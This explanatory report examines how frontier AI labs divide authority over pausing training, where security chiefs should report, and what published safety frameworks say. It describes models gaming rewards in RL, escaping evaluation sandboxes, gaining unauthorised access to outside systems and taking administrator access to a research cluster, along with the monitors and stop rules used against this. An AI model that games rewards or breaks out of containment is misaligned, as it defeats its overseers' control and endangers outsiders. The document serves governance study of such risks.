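# Security leadership in AI labs and who has a say in decisions to pause training

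## The roles, the kinds of slowdown and the kinds of say

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their research leaders choose which models to train and when. Their security leaders protect the company's systems and data, including model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their training, partly for security reasons. Such decisions depend on how a lab divides authority, including who has a say in whether to halt its most valuable work and whether security leaders answer to research leaders.

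### What a lab can stop

Labs build a large model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data, in a run that can occupy a computing cluster for months. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Each task comes with an RL environment, meaning the tools the model may use and the rule for scoring its attempt. Evaluation tests what a model can do without changing the model.

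A model only makes predictions during pretraining, but in RL and many evaluations it runs code, calls tools and sometimes reaches the internet. Labs therefore confine it to a sandbox, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as an isolated virtual computer that executes the model's actions. Evaluations carry an added risk because labs often turn off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do.

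All of this runs as jobs on a cluster, and engineers can stop a job. Stopping doesn't have to destroy the work, because labs save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training. After seeing signs that a model was gaming its rewards, Anthropic's researchers threw away three days of RL in February 2026 and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

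### Who does what

The chief executive runs the company and makes management's final decisions on money, launches and senior appointments. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the company, sometimes through a committee for a particular risk. Because boards meet only at intervals, they can set rules for an emergency but can hardly make decisions during one.

A chief scientist usually sets the scientific direction and a chief research officer manages the research organisation, but the division between the roles varies from lab to lab. When Mark Chen became OpenAI's chief research officer, the company made him responsible for progress in both "capability and safety" and for turning research into products faster (*Leadership updates*, 2025). A chief scientist may be at the top of the research hierarchy or one level down. At Meta, for example, the chief scientist of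 the new superintelligence group would report to a chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2025).

The chief information security officer (CISO) is an older and more standard post. TechTarget's *What is a CISO (chief information security officer)?* defines it as the senior executive who develops and implements the programme that protects a company's communications, systems and assets from internal and external threats. The CISO often reports to the chief information officer, who runs the company's computing, or directly to the board. For US government agencies, NIST's *chief information security officer* entry includes the link to the chief information officer in its definition of the post. Both descriptions rest on the assumption that the systems that need protection belong to an IT department. In an AI lab, the most sensitive systems are research clusters, and the CISO's natural counterpart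 is arguably the head of research.

A head of safety leads the work of keeping models from causing serious harm, which includes testing them for dangerous abilities and judging whether the safeguards are good enough. Some labs give part of this job to a committee. OpenAI, for example, has a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from several departments.

The abbreviation CRO can mean chief research officer or chief risk officer, a separate role common in banks. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes the chief risk officer as the most senior executive responsible for risk management, who reports on how much risk the company is taking. A chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust those reports. This arrangement comes from the Three Lines Model, a way of dividing up risk work in which internal audit is separate from everyone else and reports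 directly to the board.

European regulators have adapted the idea to AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that labs can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets out a division of labour that counts as sufficient:

- A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives whose departments create the risk, such as a head of research, own it and must manage it.
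- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor or similar party gives the board assurance that the whole process is adequate.

Under this scheme, the head of research is responsible for the risks the models pose and is also subject to someone else's checks. The Commission's example job titles do not include a CISO, so each lab must decide for itself where its security chief fits.

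### Security, safety and alignment

Security protects systems and weights from intruders, insiders and now the models themselves. Safety is the wider effort to keep a model from doing serious harm, whether because a person misuses it or because of its own behaviour. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes it as the work of making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". A spy copying the weights is a security problem, while a customer extracting instructions for a weapon is a safety problem, which can happen even when the model does exactly what its user asks.

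When a model under test breaks out of its sandbox to cheat, the incident can involve alignment, security and safety at once. The motive is an alignment problem, the hole in the sandbox is a security problem, and any attack on outsiders is a harm that safety teams exist to prevent. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations in 2026, and Anthropic blamed both operational security and two alignment failings. In its technical report on a more serious incident of its own, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit neatly into the traditional categories, and that responding to it can take specialists from several teams.

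In that second incident, in July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. This is the plainest reason why security now bears on research decisions. A CISO's adversaries used to be people, but the European Commission now counts AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and Anthropic names "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" as a risk it must contend with. If a model in training can attack the machines that train it, the research cluster falls within the CISO's domain, and the CISO has to have a view on the training run.

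OpenAI acknowledged that its new security standards for research had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In August 2026, a security standard left many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, idle until engineers could move them to better-protected environments.

A CISO's security controls can solve only part of the problem. In the incidents Anthropic reported that July, its models were running in an outside contractor's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. The models did not defeat Anthropic's own defences.

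### Kinds of slowdown

Both companies call what they did "pacing", a word loose enough to cover several quite different acts.

The smallest kind of slowdown is stopping a single job. Anthropic has built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it automatically blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a human, so no one has to approve the stop first.

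A lab can also pause a whole class of workloads, meaning jobs or sets of similar jobs on the cluster. Right after the July incident, OpenAI paused every run of a frontier model on its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It later paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It had taken a milder step in April, when it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. During that freeze, reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults.

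Holding a planned run means not starting it until some condition is met. On 18 August, OpenAI was holding its largest planned RL run while smaller runs produced evidence about the model's behaviour. Delaying a run is similar but sets a date for the start. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A delay is easily mistaken for a pause. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, but its headline calls pretraining "paused" when the run had not begun. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay, calls "stopping or pausing AI development" both infeasible and undesirable.

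Moving staff slows research without halting any training run. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from RL, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to alignment and related projects. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers out of pretraining and RL.

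Lastly, a lab can finish a model and delay its release. Formal checks tend to happen at this stage. The European Commission, for example, asks for a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, with lighter tests earlier. But delaying release does not prevent harm from a model that is dangerous during training. The model that did most of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

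These acts differ in how fast someone has to decide and in who bears the burden. The times below are rough estimates based on the 2026 cases and the nature of each decision; no lab has published a schedule like this.

| Slowdown | Usual time to decide | Who bears the cost first |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping one job | Seconds to an hour | The team running the job |
| Pausing a class of workloads | Hours to a few days | Every research team that uses the same tools |
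| Holding a planned run | Days to weeks | Research leadership, whose schedule slips |
| Delaying a start | Weeks | The whole company, which may lose ground to rivals |
| Moving staff | Weeks | The teams that lose people |
| Delaying a release | Days to weeks | Product and sales teams, and waiting customers |

The short decisions fall to whoever is awake. The long ones reach the chief executive, and leave time for argument.

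### Kinds of say

"Having a say", like "pacing", can mean several things. The strongest form is the power to decide, where a person's choice takes effect when they make it. Someone with a veto can block another person's proposal but cannot put through their own. If someone has a right to be consulted, the decider must hear them out but can overrule them. An adviser has less say than that, because the decider does not have to ask them. Someone who raises an alarm makes others look at a problem but does not determine what they do about it. Someone with only a right to be informed is told the outcome.

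OpenAI's arrangements contain several of these at once. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, so it is an adviser, however influential. Its monitoring system raises alarms, and for the most serious alerts it urgently calls the safety, security and research teams. The people who respond may end the experiment, so they have the power to decide. By default, OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The published rule names the three teams but no individual, and it does not specify what happens if two teams want to stop and the third is sure that nothing is wrong.

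Stop authority, the power to halt an activity without anyone else's consent, should also be distinguished from restart approval, the power to decide that it may resume. An engineer's power to stop a run at night means little if a manager can restart it the next morning. OpenAI's list of the decisions that its new incident protocol must assign has separate items for pausing or terminating an activity and for "approving restoration". A suspicion is enough to stop a run, but a restart should require some evidence that the suspicion was wrong or that engineers have fixed the fault. After July, OpenAI's staff went through the halted workloads one at a time, and in the spring Anthropic required every repaired RL environment to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

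### An alert at 2 a.m.

An invented case shows how these powers combine. A lab is three weeks into a large RL run on 20,000 chips, which cost $2.50 each per hour, or $50,000 an hour in total. At 2 a.m. a monitor reports that the model, in several sandboxes, has been trying passwords on an internal server it should not be using. The system pages a security engineer, a safety researcher and a research engineer. The lab has a 30-minute rule like OpenAI's. Here is who holds each power if the CISO reports to the chief research officer, and if the CISO reports to the chief executive.

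| Power | CISO under the chief research officer | CISO under the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | The monitor, or anyone on call | The monitor, or anyone on call |
| Stop the run | The research engineer, on the others' advice | Any of the three, alone |
| Approve the restart | The head of training | The chief research officer and the CISO, each with a veto |
| Settle a disagreement | The chief research officer | The chief executive |
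| Be informed | The CISO, in the morning | The chief executive, in the morning; a board committee if the halt lasts more than a day |

Under the first chart, the security engineer cannot tell whether any of the passwords worked. The research engineer has seen three such alerts turn out to be false that month, judges that this one is false too, and lets the run continue until the head of training wakes at seven. The CISO hears about it at nine. A CISO who objects can take the matter to the chief research officer, who is also responsible for finishing the run on time.

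Under the second chart, the security engineer is still unsure at 2.30 and stops the run. The cluster saves a checkpoint and goes idle. By 10.30 the CISO and the chief research officer are both satisfied by the logs, and training resumes after an eight-hour pause that left $400,000 of computing unused.

If the passwords were out of date and never worked, the second lab wasted $400,000 that the first lab saved. If one of them worked, the model in the first lab had access to a server for five hours before anyone senior looked into it.

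The example combines the CISO's reporting line with the power to stop training, but a real lab could set them separately. It could keep the CISO under the chief research officer and still let the security engineer stop any run, or it could have the CISO report to the chief executive and give security no power over training. If the engineer could stop runs, the reporting line would still matter, though less visibly, because it would determine who sets the security team's budget and pay and who reviews the engineer's judgement after a $400,000 false alarm.

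## Arguments for and against separating security from research leadership

The argument for taking security out of the research organisation has three premises: delays set back research leaders, people tend to discount risks that get in the way of their own goals, and subordinates rarely overrule their superiors. If all three are true, the people who check the research should not report to the people who run it. Each premise is plausible but slightly weaker than it looks.

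### The conflict of interest

A delay immediately disrupts research leaders' schedules, leaves their staff waiting for chips, and may let a rival finish first. Governance researcher Jonas Schuett discusses labs' promises to pause in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. He argues that because a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are good enough, and they may follow the company's safety policy only superficially.

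An incident would hurt research leaders too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether staff still understand what automated research produces, notes that a lab's leadership has its own reasons to keep that understanding. Haste can also be expensive. Schuett recalls that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, about $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. These incentives reduce the conflict but don't remove it, because a pause is certain to delay research right away, while an incident might never happen and might mostly harm outsiders.

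The same reasoning applies to the CISO, though advocates of separation mention this less often. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that many frontier AI experts hold equity in frontier AI companies. A CISO with a large shareholding loses money when a launch is delayed, regardless of who they report to.

Schuett points out that the people who build a model often run its evaluations during training, and may play down worrying results without knowing it. In *Financial Risk Management*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar quote an executive at a troubled bank in 2008 who described senior managers as "addicted to the revenues and arrogant about the risks". Research leaders do sometimes act against their own schedule, as Anthropic's did when they threw away three days of RL, but the worry is about much larger sacrifices. A better objection is that security staff are biased too, since they get blamed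 for a break-in but get no credit when a run finishes early.

Subordinates' concerns can usually be sidelined without an open confrontation like the one in Schuett's example, in which a research lead threatens to fire an engineer for raising a concern about a model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that managers at each level have incentives to pass on good news, so only a small fraction of the relevant information may reach the top. A concern can therefore be lost before a superior has the chance to overrule it.

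A lab could protect dissenters without moving them to another department by promising, as Toyota does on its assembly lines, that nobody will suffer for stopping work. That promise is easy to enforce if a dissenter is fired, but hard to enforce if their promotion comes two years late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that challenges should come from people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.

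Even if all the premises hold, separation within a company can only be partial, because everyone there reports to somebody who wants the next model. A CISO who reports to the chief executive instead of the research chief still has a boss with a similar conflict of interest, though one who also has to answer for a security incident. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the person with authority to order a stop should not report to the chief executive at all. The Institute of Internal Auditors wrote that staff who monitor risk from within a company are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

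### Where each person would stop

A hypothetical example gives a sense of the size of the bias. A lab sees signs that a model in training might break out of its sandbox. An incident would cost $5 billion, including harm to outsiders, and a delay to fix the problem would cost $40 million. Pausing is worth the cost if the probability of an incident exceeds 0.8% ($40 million divided by $5 billion).

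The head of research weighs the full cost of the delay but only a fifth of the cost of the incident, or $1 billion, and so stops only when the risk exceeds 4%. The head of security weighs the full cost of the incident but only a tenth of the cost of the delay, or $4 million, and so stops when the risk exceeds 0.08%.

| Risk of an incident | Expected loss from continuing | Head of research | Head of security |
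|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $2.5m | Continues, rightly | Continues, rightly |
| 0.3% | $15m | Continues, rightly | Stops, wasting $25m |
| 2% | $100m | Continues, losing $60m on average | Stops, rightly |
| 5% | $250m | Stops, rightly | Stops, rightly |

The head of research can do more damage in a single decision. When the risk is just below 4%, continuing costs $160 million more than stopping, whereas the head of security can waste at most the $40 million cost of a delay. But low-risk alerts are probably much more common than high-risk ones. If the lab gets twenty alerts a year at 0.3% risk and one at 2%, the head of security wastes $500 million and the head of research loses $60 million.

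So the conflict-of-interest argument favours giving the decision to someone affected by both costs, in most companies the chief executive, rather than to security. Even the chief executive may require too high a risk before pausing. If $3 billion of the harm would fall on outsiders and the chief executive ignores it, the break-even point rises from 0.8% to 2%.

The example also treats the probability as known, but someone has to estimate it. Suppose the true risk is 2%, but a security chief who reports to the head of research lowers the estimate to 0.5% before it reaches the chief executive. Even an impartial chief executive would then let the run continue. The risk of a distorted estimate may be the best reason to care about reporting lines, and it applies even if security has no power to stop a run.

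### When an independent reviewer fails

Landier and colleagues built a formal model of this problem in 2009, with a trader in place of the research head and a risk manager in place of the CISO. The trader proposes one of two assets that have the same expected value but different levels of risk. Because the trader shares in gains but not in losses, he leans towards the riskier one. A public signal indicates which asset will pay off and is right more than half the time. The risk manager then learns how much capital the purchase would tie up, and approves or refuses it.

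Suppose the signal favours the safer asset. The trader will propose it only if

θ × F(θh₂) × g₂ > (1 − θ) × F((1 − θ)h₁) × g₁

Here g₁ and g₂ are the trader's rewards if the riskier or the safer asset succeeds, and h₁ and h₂ are the risk manager's. F gives the probability that the capital cost is low enough for the risk manager to approve. The left side is the trader's expected reward from following the signal, and the right side is the expected reward from pushing the riskier asset anyway. The risk manager's main effect is to deter bad proposals, because a trader who expects a refusal doesn't make them.

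In an example with invented numbers, the signal is right 70% of the time, the chance of approval rises in proportion to the manager's expected reward, and the manager earns the same for either success. The trader then behaves well until the riskier asset pays 5.4 times as much as the safer one, which is (0.7/0.3) squared. With a manager who approves everything, the limit is 2.3 times. Doubling the reviewing manager's reward for the riskier success lowers the limit from 5.4 to 2.7, which removes most of the benefit of having a reviewer.

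In the general model, independence also becomes less effective as the trader's pay grows more sensitive to big wins, or as the riskier asset gets even riskier. Favours can defeat it too. For example, a trader could offer the risk manager a lucrative career on the trading side in return for lax supervision, and such a favour is easier to offer when the trader stands to gain more.

The analogy with trading is loose because labs don't pay a bonus for each training run. But equity can reward a breakthrough much as a bonus rewards a winning trade, and a move into research leadership could serve as a favour. A lab that has its CISO report to the chief executive but pays the CISO mostly in shares has dealt with the bias from reporting to research leadership, but not the bias from equity.

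### The three lines model

The Three Lines Model, which the European Commission adapted for its code, is large companies' standard way of deciding who should check whom. The people who do the work are the first line, the specialists who monitor and challenge them are the second, and internal audit is the third. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to an AI developer. Research project leaders would manage the risks of their projects, and an executive such as the chief scientific officer would be ultimately responsible. A risk team under a chief risk officer would monitor them, with help from lawyers and compliance staff. Internal audit would examine the work of both lines.

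Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between executives, because each may rely on the other. He would also generally avoid giving the monitoring to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, who rarely think of risk management as their role. This is awkward for labs because those teams understand the risks best.

The model spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75% reported that their organisation followed it. He found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Some critics say that monitoring staff are too close to the people who make the money, lack the skill to challenge them, and see only what those people choose to show. Others fear a false sense of security, since "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett replies that companies can avoid these failures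 by implementing the model well, which is fair but implies that an organisation's structure is not enough on its own to prevent them.

Internal audit is the most independent part of the scheme. In his paper on the subject, Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a lab's commitments to pause are meaningful. They could also receive confidential complaints. He acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both auditing and AI.

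Audit is also slow relative to model releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit would happen about once every three models. They also consider quarterly and continuous auditing, which would be more disruptive. They judge that auditing a lab's access controls, monitoring and weight protection would cause only moderate friction, because that work is usually off the critical path to a release. Auditors who can read logs and code give better assurance, but each of them is another person who could leak what they read.

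The model is much less clear about the CISO. The IIA's earlier guidance listed information security among the concerns of second-line staff, but the IIA replaced that guidance on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Under the new text, second-line staff should keep enough organisational separation to notice emerging risks, according to the summary by Mims (2026) in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. The new text lists no example functions. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management commentator Marks asks whether information security belongs in both lines, since it designs and runs controls as well as advising and challenging others.

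Security staff in an AI lab surely both build safeguards and judge safety. The CISO's staff may build the sandbox, run the monitors, and then decide whether an experiment is safe to run there. Separating the CISO from research stops researchers from assessing their own work, but security staff still assess theirs, so someone outside the security team has to test the sandbox.

### Adviser, veto or rule

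People who favour separation disagree about what powers the separate person should have. Campos and colleagues want a chief risk officer who advises and challenges senior managers but makes no risk decisions, because an adviser who also made those decisions would have the same conflict. In their scheme, the power to stop development comes from a rule the company writes in advance. The company sets the level of risk it will tolerate, then decides how much protection each level of dangerous capability requires. If the protection falls short, the company pauses development.

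In their fictional example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, the company must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A rule like this settles the decision in advance, so nobody has to win an argument under pressure. But it covers only dangers that somebody foresaw. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that rules relocate discretion rather than eliminate it, and here research leaders may still control the measurement.

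They would rather give the power to a person. Their proposed supervisor works inside the lab but is paid from a pooled fund, and can block the actions on a short published list: starting a run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox. The supervisor needs technical, managerial and financial independence, a test they borrow from NASA. They expect half-measures to fail because a lab might write the list so that it never applies, or keep the right to end the supervisor's contract. To detect these problems, they suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension.

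People with formal power may still not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had been concerned about it for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They also concede that no governance theory establishes that their measures would work.

If the security lead can only advise on pausing a training run, the research head remains clearly responsible for the outcome but may ignore the advice. A veto is harder to ignore, but the research head may then stop worrying about the risks and treat the lack of a veto as approval. A veto that expires might partly avoid both problems. For example, security could pause a run for 48 hours, after which the chief executive would have to decide in writing whether to resume it.

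### The case for keeping security inside research

Advocates of integration argue first that security staff need to understand the research. A security engineer has to distinguish a model that is clumsily exploring its sandbox from one that is attacking it, which requires familiarity with the task, the tools and the reward. An outsider may have to ask the research team to explain the logs, which would make the check less independent.

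Integration also involves security staff early enough to influence research decisions. Researchers make many of the decisions that matter for security months before any alarm, when they choose which tools a model may use and where its weights will be stored. Campos and colleagues argue that most risk work should happen before the final training run, partly because strong containment takes a long time to build. A CISO who first hears of a run on the day it is due to start can only approve or refuse it, and refusing that late is very expensive.

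Separating security from research leadership can also make disputes slower to settle. A boss shared by the two leaders can settle a dispute between them in minutes. If they report to different executives, the dispute may have to go to the chief executive, who might not be available right away.

Finally, a separate team may be easy to ignore. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on institutional theory, warn that organisations often adopt structures that make them look legitimate but don't affect daily practice. Researchers who regard security as an outside police force will learn to work around it. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) adds that when departments keep their risk information to themselves, threats to the whole company become harder to detect. It cautions that independence "does not mean complete isolation". The article also cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk,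 audit and compliance professionals in which only 9% reported a mature effort to coordinate such work, so separate teams can't assume that they will cooperate without deliberate effort.

Most of these points concern where security staff sit and what they see, and have little to do with who sets their pay. A lab could place security engineers in every training team and include them in design meetings, while a CISO outside research hires, promotes and protects them. However, people who work with a team every day tend to adopt its outlook. Rotating the engineers would help, but with each rotation the lab would lose some of the knowledge that justified embedding them.

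This reply does not answer one argument for integration, which is that a research chief who controls the security budget and will be blamed for a break-in has reason to build security into the work from the start. If someone else has the job, researchers may come to see security as an obstacle imposed by another department. The strength of this argument depends on whether the research chief would actually be blamed.

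### Five places for a CISO

Labs have more options than placing security inside or outside research. The table compares four possible bosses for the head of security, along with direct access to the board, which a lab could combine with any of them.

| Arrangement | What it offers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under the head of research | Early knowledge of planned runs and quick decisions | The boss bears the cost of every stop and can soften every warning |
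| Under the head of infrastructure | Control over the machines, networks and access rights | The boss's goals may be uptime and busy chips, which a stop harms |
| Under the chief executive | A boss who answers for both delay and incident | The CISO competes for attention and may hear of research plans late |
| Under a risk or legal officer | Distance from research targets, and a boss whose job is to challenge | The boss may lack technical knowledge or treat security as paperwork |
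| Direct access to the board, alongside any boss | A route around an executive who buries a warning | Directors meet rarely and may know little about training |

In September 2016, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a joint body of US financial regulators, issued guidance on information security at banks, according to NCUA's *Financial Regulators Release Revised Information Security Booklet* (2016). The guidance asks banks to have an information security officer who is independent of IT operations staff and reports directly to the board or senior management, according to JD Supra's *FFIEC Offers Guidance on Information Security Exams*. In an AI lab, the nearest equivalent of IT operations is whoever runs the research clusters. By analogy, the guidance is an argument against putting the CISO under infrastructure, or under research if research runs its own machines.

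Having the CISO report to a risk or legal officer could reduce conflicts of interest, but it is hard to reconcile with Campos and colleagues' scheme, in which the chief risk officer owns no risks. A CISO operates controls every day, so a chief risk officer who manages the CISO becomes responsible for controls that the risk team is supposed to challenge. A mixed committee is another possibility. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, has a governance board that includes its top lawyer, the head of its technology-risk team and two executives in charge of responsible AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave G42 half marks for having people who can advise and challenge management, assuming that this board does so.

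Board access works best as a supplement to the CISO's place in management. The IIA's earlier guidance treated a direct line to the board as consistent with a chief risk officer's being part of management, and the same should apply to a CISO. The board can't settle a dispute that needs an immediate decision, but the CISO's access to it can deter an executive from suppressing a warning. This access protects the CISO much better if the board must also approve the CISO's dismissal.

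On these arguments alone, the best compromise seems to be a CISO who reports to the chief executive, meets regularly and privately with a board committee, and keeps staff inside the training teams. A small lab might reasonably choose differently, because its chief executive may effectively be the head of research.

### Two reviewers under one boss

Separation has another possible benefit, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Two people who judge a danger independently can catch more than one.

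In a second invented example, a security reviewer and a research reviewer each catch 60% of real dangers and raise a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. Their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop a run, a danger gets through only when both miss it, in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of dangerous cases, so together they catch 84%. A safe run continues only if neither raises an alarm, in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of safe cases, so false alarms rise to 19%. If both must agree before a run stops, they catch 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of dangers and stop only 1% of safe runs.

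The value of an extra reviewer depends on how common real dangers are. Take 1,000 cases with the costs from the earlier example, of which three would end in a $5 billion incident if nobody stopped them. Compared with a single reviewer, letting either of two people stop a run prevents about $3.6 billion of losses on average and adds about $3.6 billion of needless delays. The lab should therefore let either reviewer stop a run if more than 0.3% of cases are dangerous, and would do better to require agreement if fewer are.

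All of this assumes that the reviewers are independent, and a shared boss can undermine that. The reviewers may agree because both know what the boss thinks or rely on the same briefing. The boss may also make each of them more reluctant to speak.

| Arrangement | Real dangers stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers, both must agree | 36% | 1% |
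| Two independent reviewers, either may stop | 84% | 19% |
| Either may stop, but one copies the other half the time | 72% | 14.5% |
| Either may stop, but one always copies the other | 60% | 10% |
| Either may stop, but pressure cuts each to 40% of dangers and 5% false alarms | 64% | about 10% |

Copying half the time removes half the gain, and constant copying removes all of it. In the last row, two reviewers whom the boss has made timid perform almost exactly like one who speaks freely. This problem is harder to notice because the company can still truthfully report that two people checked the run.

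Giving security and research separate bosses doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Two reviewers who rely on the same faulty monitor will miss the same attack, whoever they report to. AI could make such shared failures more common. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes labs as gradually delegating research and development to AI agents, including high-level decisions such as safety assessments. If the security and research reviewers both ask the same model whether an alert is serious, the lab may get only one opinion from its two departments.

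## What company frameworks and laws say about who may stop training

Most frontier labs publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out what safeguards a model's dangerous abilities call for and who judges whether those safeguards are good enough. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection for model weights and conditions for halting a release.

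A framework is good evidence of who holds authority on paper but weak evidence of how anyone uses it. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Nobody could have learned this from the policy itself; it became public because Anthropic reviewed its own conduct and published the result.

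### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability that could cause severe harm: biological and chemical work, hacking, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each ability has two thresholds. A model rated "High" significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. A model rated "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

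A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified what protections would be adequate for a Critical model.

Staff members report on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

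The advisory group is weaker than its place in this sequence suggests. Company leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The group must also try to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Rosenbacke and colleagues judged a reviewer's independence by who can fire the reviewer, and here the people whose decisions the group reviews have that power. However, the chief executive makes the final decision, not the head of research.

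The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases. This could matter a great deal for training because the framework mainly covers planned releases and significant AI agents that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI tests a model partway through development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A research prototype like the one in the July incident could easily go unreviewed.

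The framework doesn't mention the CISO, even though security is a condition for developing a model rated High. An appendix lists the necessary controls, such as isolated workloads, security staff on call around the clock, and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. Reports on whether these controls work go to company leadership.

Suppose a CISO working under these rules decides that the sandbox for next week's RL run is too weak. The CISO can take this to the advisory group, which has no seat reserved for security. If the danger is developing rapidly, the group can use a fast track, and its chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The chief executive then decides whether the run goes ahead. The board could reverse that decision, but only if it learned of the dispute. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts gives security staff more power,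 but only after a monitor has found something during a run.

The terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025 also let the board committee require safety measures, including halting a release. They don't explicitly let it halt training, although the board's general power to reverse decisions presumably covers both.

### A second document, and an unfinished rewrite

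OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with the law. It covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

This second document lists the CISO among the people who may propose changes to its text, along with the general counsel, the chief compliance officer and the head of preparedness. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. The legal department runs the process for changing the document, and material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee. The CISO can therefore suggest a new rule about dangerous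 models but has no stated role in applying such rules.

OpenAI first had to apply the halt rule to a real model on 7 August 2026, when it determined that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, the first time it had put a model at that level. On a strict reading, the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified Critical-level standards. OpenAI paused many Astra workloads but let others continue if they met its strictest security requirements. This may be consistent with the rule, because the halt ends once OpenAI writes the standards. But because OpenAI can end the halt this way, the rule is a much weaker promise than the word "halt" suggests.

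The framework's vagueness had drawn criticism from the start. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the April 2025 version's clearer structure but complains that OpenAI never says how confident it must be that its safeguards work. The post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

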